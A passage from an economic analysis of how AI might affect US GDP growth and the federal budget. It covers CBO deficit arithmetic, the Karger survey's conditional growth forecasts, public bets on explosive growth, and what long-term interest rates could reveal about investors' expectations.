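CBO puts the 2026 primary deficit, which excludes interest payments, at 2.6 percent of GDP and debt at 101 percent. To keep debt from rising as a share of GDP, growth therefore has to exceed the interest rate by about 2.6 points. At the interest rates of 4 to 5 percent that Swagel assumed, nominal growth would have to be 6.6 to 7.6 percent, close to his estimate of 7 to 8 percent. He subtracted about 2 points for inflation to get real growth.

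But the government still pays less than that on its existing debt. CBO's figures for 2026 imply interest payments of 3.2 percent of GDP, an average rate of about 3.2 percent. At that rate, nominal growth of about 5.7 percent would be enough, or 3.7 percent after inflation, which is within Penn Wharton's range. The higher figure will matter more as the Treasury replaces maturing bonds at current rates.

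Bessent's 3 percent can work only if the primary deficit also shrinks or interest rates stay low. Faster growth would help shrink the primary deficit, because tax revenue rises with incomes and Congress need not raise every programme's budget to match. The administration's forecast also assumes low interest rates. According to its table, rates one point higher throughout would add $3.8 trillion to deficits between 2026 and 2036, nearly as much as growth one point slower. If AI raised growth and interest rates by one point each, the higher interest costs would cancel most of the gain to the budget.

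Even Furman's forecast, which would put GDP growth at about 2.5 percent, falls short of all three estimates.

### Why AI could also raise spending

Faster growth raises some federal spending automatically. Social Security bases a new retiree's pension on past earnings, adjusted for the growth of average wages, so if AI raises wages, later retirees receive larger pensions. The effect builds slowly because existing pensions rise only with prices. This fits the White House's table, in which slower growth leaves spending almost unchanged for several years and then reduces it by $46 billion in 2036. Faster growth should do the opposite, with the extra spending offsetting only about 5 percent of the extra revenue that year. That share would keep rising as more people retired on higher pensions.

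*AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) reports economists' view that AI-driven productivity could reduce deficits by $2.2 trillion. By the $300 billion rule, that corresponds to about 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. The economists also warn that other effects of AI could offset some of the savings. If AI improves medicine and people live longer, the government pays for more years of pensions and health care. If countries compete to build military AI, defence spending rises.

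AI's effect on jobs could matter sooner. Workers who lose their jobs to AI pay less tax and may claim unemployment benefits or retire early. Even without a rise in unemployment, the Treasury could collect less tax from the same GDP if income shifted from wages to profits, because payroll taxes apply only to earnings. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32 percent higher but total labour income hardly rises, so payroll tax revenue would hardly rise either.

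A budget office that raises its growth forecast for AI also has to revise its forecasts for interest rates, wages, employment and life expectancy. These side effects hardly matter when the adjustment is as small as CBO's 0.1 percentage points, but with an adjustment of a full point they could determine whether AI improves the budget at all.

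## What experts expect if AI advances rapidly

A budget office's single growth forecast combines its beliefs about how fast AI will improve with its beliefs about how better AI would affect the economy. This overall best guess is called an unconditional forecast. A conditional forecast separates the two beliefs by estimating how fast GDP would grow if AI reached a stated level of ability, whether or not the forecaster expects it to.

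Suppose a forecaster sees an 85 percent chance that AI advances slowly and GDP grows by 2 percent a year, and a 15 percent chance that AI advances rapidly and GDP grows by 6 percent. Her average forecast is 2.6 percent (0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 6), which looks only mildly optimistic, but she doesn't expect 2.6 percent in either case. After ten years, GDP would be 47 percent larger in the rapid case than in the slow one. Her median forecast is even less informative about the rapid case, because it would be 2 percent even if she expected rapid AI to bring growth of 20 percent.

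### The Karger survey

The most detailed conditional forecasts come from Karger and colleagues, who surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions, in this case mostly from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts could earn $100 an hour.

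Respondents first gave the chance that each of three scenarios would best describe AI at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No freelance engineer can outperform AI |
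| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many firms use it. An ability counts only if AI can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as people. The other groups gave the rapid scenario similar probabilities, ranging from 13 percent among superforecasters to 18 percent among the public.

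Respondents then forecast average GDP growth for two five-year periods. Karger and colleagues combine the AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

| Median forecast | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Rapid, high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2025–2029** | | | | | |
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
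| Public | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| **2045–2049** | | | | | |
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| AI experts | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Public | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

*Percent a year. The high end is a rate that respondents gave a 10 percent chance of exceeding.*

The economists' 2.5 percent is above the usual forecasts from government agencies and private firms, which are about 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. Of the nine medium-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, only the White House's was higher. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast of economists and AI experts combined was 3.5 percent for the late 2020s and 4.0 percent for the late 2040s. The US economy grew by 4.1 percent a year from 1951 to 1973, so the typical expert expects AI that can outperform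 people at most tasks to return growth to close to its postwar rate. No group's median was near 30 percent.

In the rapid scenario, economists expect labour productivity to grow by 4.0 percent a year in the late 2040s, half a percentage point faster than GDP. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, which would shrink the labour force by about half a percent a year if the adult population stayed the same. They attribute roughly half of that fall to AI and the rest mostly to ageing.

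The timing of the questions makes the growth forecasts harder to interpret. The first growth period ends at the start of 2030, before AI would have reached the abilities that the rapid scenario describes for the end of that year. The second begins 14 years later, so the survey has no forecasts for the 2030s, when a boom caused by rapid AI would be most likely to begin. Karger and colleagues fill the gap by assuming that growth changes steadily between the two periods, and find that GDP in 2050 would be 25 percent larger in the rapid scenario than in the economists' unconditional forecast. If growth instead averaged 6 percent in the 2030s and then fell back, every answer in the table could still be right, but GDP in 2050 would be over a quarter larger than their estimate for the rapid scenario.

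At least one respondent, an economist, wrote that AI will add the most to growth while firms are adopting it, so if they finish by 2045, growth could be much lower over the following five years.

### Reasons for modest forecasts

Economists who expected only modest growth from powerful AI most often cited slow adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. One wrote that the median manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity. This economist expected AI to spread faster, but not fast enough to transform the economy within five years.

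Many experts also expected other forces to hold growth back, including trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration. Shortages of power, chips and data centres could limit the amount of AI that firms can run. One economist doubted that consumers could afford to buy much more if most of the gains went to a few owners, and added that many uses of ChatGPT aren't counted in GDP.

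Superforecasters relied mainly on historical growth rates, while AI policy researchers wrote more than other groups about the chance that an investment bubble would burst.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect growth of only 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. By then, firms would have had about 15 years to adopt AI that was already as cheap and reliable as people. A low forecast for that period makes more sense if the boom is already over, if many people have stopped working, or if bottlenecks still limit output.

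Some respondents with moderate forecasts also thought extreme outcomes were possible in both directions, which the medians in the table barely reflect. One economist forecast 3.5 percent growth for 2025–2029 but gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050. This economist entered −100 percent as the low end of the range and 20 percent growth as the high end, to represent "material utopia for all".

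### Disagreement about AI and about economics

In his 2025 essay *Forecasts of AI and Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about future growth because they disagree about how good AI will become: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, sceptics and enthusiasts would make similar growth forecasts if they agreed on what AI could do.

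Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one and started from a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between scenario averages

They then divided each part into the uncertainty of individual forecasters and the differences between forecasters.

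| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for over 50 times as much variance in growth forecasts as their disagreement about AI progress. Both are small compared with individual economists' uncertainty about growth, which is wide even within a given scenario. The results for AI experts are similar.

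A simpler comparison supports this conclusion. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast growth of 2.6 percent for 2025–2029, and the rest forecast 2.2 percent. When told to assume the rapid scenario, the first group forecast 3.3 percent and the second 3.5 percent, so the economists who expected faster AI progress did not expect it to have larger effects on growth.

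But the 0.3 percent is so low partly because economists' average growth forecasts for the rapid scenario and the merged slower one differ by only about one percentage point, a gap calculated from the published variances. With a gap that small, people can disagree a great deal about the probability of rapid AI and still make nearly the same growth forecast. The variance from this disagreement rises with the square of the gap. If economists expected rapid AI to add ten points to growth, the same disagreement about its probability would produce 100 times as much variance, which would exceed the variance from today's disagreement about its effects.

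The decomposition is therefore good evidence about this group of economists and weaker evidence about the wider debate, which includes people who expect growth of 15 or 30 percent. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so two people who both accept it might picture very different AI capabilities, and the method would treat the resulting gap between their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because respondents who departed from the scenarios usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

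### Who answered, and how consistently

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 2.5 percent of them are in the final sample. The participating economists were younger and less experienced than those invited, and 60 percent worked in Europe, compared with 41 percent of those invited. Only two came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. To correct for these differences, the researchers gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents, which lowered the economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress from 4.0 to 3.5 percent. They couldn't correct for differences in opinion between experts willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and those who weren't.

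The survey page also showed a graph of past growth, which may have pulled answers towards past rates. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, so nobody knows how well they can forecast the 2040s.

Weighting the economists' median forecast for each scenario by its average probability gives 2.5 percent growth for 2025–2029, which matches their unconditional forecast. For the AI experts, the same calculation gives 3.7 percent for the late 2040s, above their unconditional median of 3.0 percent. This gap suggests that 3.0 percent understates the growth they expect on average, since a small chance of very fast growth raises an average more than a median. It doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, because medians don't have to average out exactly.

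Some respondents contradicted themselves. An unconditional forecast should lie between the lowest and highest of the three conditional ones, and Karger and colleagues excluded answers that failed this test. They first let the experts correct their forecasts, and then excluded the GDP answers of three to five economists, depending on the period. They did not contact the public to ask for corrections, and excluded more than a quarter of the public's GDP answers.

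A second panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20 percent, twice as high as in the main survey, but their growth forecast for 2025–2029 was still 2.5 percent. This would make sense if they expect rapid AI to add only about a percentage point to growth. The panel also included 51 computer scientists, whose median growth forecasts for the rapid scenario were 5.0 percent for the late 2020s and 5.5 percent for the late 2040s, compared with 3.0 and 4.0 percent from the economists.

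### The rapid scenario in December 2026

Most respondents answered before the largest AI advances of 2026. By December, AI had met part of the rapid scenario's description of research by settling famous open problems, but only in mathematics and theoretical computer science. That goes beyond the slow scenario, in which people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. But AI has not invented the materials that revolutionise energy storage or the cures for individual patients' cancers that the rapid scenario also describes.

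In software, AI is between the slow and rapid scenarios. Models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Anthropic reported a best score of only 49 percent on FrontierCode 2.0 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The benchmark grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. A freelance engineer whose clients rejected half of the work would struggle to keep them, so AI does not yet outperform every human engineer.

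Robots are furthest behind. No company sells one that can both wash the dishes and repair the plumbing in any home it enters. Even if AI could do all office work, physical work would still limit growth.

If economists answered the survey again today, many would probably give the rapid scenario a higher probability. But based on their own conditional forecasts, raising it from 14 to 50 percent would add only about 0.4 percentage points to their average growth forecast. To forecast much faster growth, they would have to expect such AI to have a larger effect on the economy.

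### Bets on productivity and growth

Some forecasters have bet money on their views, so unlike survey respondents, they lose something if they are wrong. The best-known bet is between Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects AI investment to raise productivity, and Robert Gordon, who thought the computer revolution was mostly over. Brynjolfsson bet that US productivity in private nonfarm business would grow by an average of more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. According to *The coming productivity growth* (2021), Gordon saw the slow growth of recent decades as a possible sign that long-term growth was ending, though he expected a small boost from the pandemic.

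Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity has grown by about 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, so he will win if it grows by at least about 0.8 percent a year from now on. If its trend fell back to 1.5 percent, the rate Syverson (2026) gives for the 2010s, he would still have about a four in five chance of winning, given how much annual figures usually vary. Revised data could also change the result. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, an essay by a friend and co-author, says he was not yet claiming victory.

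If Brynjolfsson wins his bet on productivity growth, it would be weak evidence about AI, because the bet doesn't specify what has to cause the growth. Karger and colleagues put productivity growth at 1.9 percent a year for 2020–2024, so he was already ahead when few firms used AI for more than a few tasks. Most of his lead seems to come from other causes, such as firms drawing on surplus staff.

Benjamin Moll arranged a bet on explosive growth in August 2026. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, his opponents win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Because the bet uses the previous peak, a recovery from a recession would not be enough on its own. If GDP per person fell by 10 percent and then rose by 15 percent, it would be only 3.5 percent above the old peak.

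| Side | Stakes |
|---|---|
| Growth reaches 15 percent | William MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 |
| It does not | Benjamin Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 |

The optimists risk $60,000 to win $240,000, so they come out ahead on average if the chance of 15 percent growth is above 20 percent. Their threshold may be higher, because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. If the boom made everyone twice as rich and halved the value of an extra dollar to them, the optimists would want the bet only if they thought the chance was at least one in three. The sceptics need only believe that the chance is below 20 percent. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives different stakes but the same odds, and adds the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson on opposite sides.

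This bet cannot settle whether official forecasts are too low. If growth rose to 5 percent and stayed there, Moll would win easily, but CBO's forecast would still be far too low. EconoTimes also reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects growth in this middle range, at 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031, if the economy avoids a recession.

Other bets run for much longer. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output will exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is undecided about whether the change would be good or bad. If it were bad enough, winning $5,000 would be little use to him, so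 bets are a poor way to measure belief in a catastrophe.

All these bets involve only a few people with unusually strong opinions, so they are weak evidence of what most economists or investors believe.

### What interest rates can show

Bond investors risk far more money, and their expectations about growth should affect long-term interest rates. In the textbook model, each extra percentage point of expected growth in consumption per person usually raises the real interest rate by 1 to 2 percentage points.

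Suppose investors think there is some chance of a boom in which consumption grows 8 points faster than usual for ten of the next thirty years. With γ at 1, the model gives the following increase in the yield of a thirty-year bond that is protected against inflation:

| Chance of the boom | Increase with γ = 1 | Increase with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
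| 100% | 2.7 | 5.3 |

*Percentage points a year. The bond makes a single payment after thirty years.*

A boom would make people about 2.2 times as rich, so with γ at 1, a dollar from the bond would be worth 45 percent as much to them as without the boom. A 10 percent chance of a boom lowers the bond's value today by about 5.5 percent, or only 0.2 percentage points a year over thirty years.

Long-term rates can therefore show whether investors are confident of explosive growth. CBO expects real rates of about 2 percent, which would be hard to explain if most investors were sure of such a boom. But nobody could detect a 10 percent chance of one from rates. Based on CBO's estimate of how debt affects interest rates, the rise in federal debt over the next ten years will by itself add almost 0.3 percentage points to them, at least as much as the increase in the first row of the table.

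A rise in long-term interest rates could also mean that investors expect a disaster, since fear of a catastrophe would push rates up just as hope of a boom would. People who doubt they will be alive in thirty years have little reason to save for that date.

Fear of losing work to AI would have the opposite effect, because worried workers save more. The model also assumes that everyone's consumption grows together. If nearly all the gains went to owners of capital, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers who expected that outcome would have no reason to save less. Real rates could then stay low even if investors expected GDP to grow quickly.
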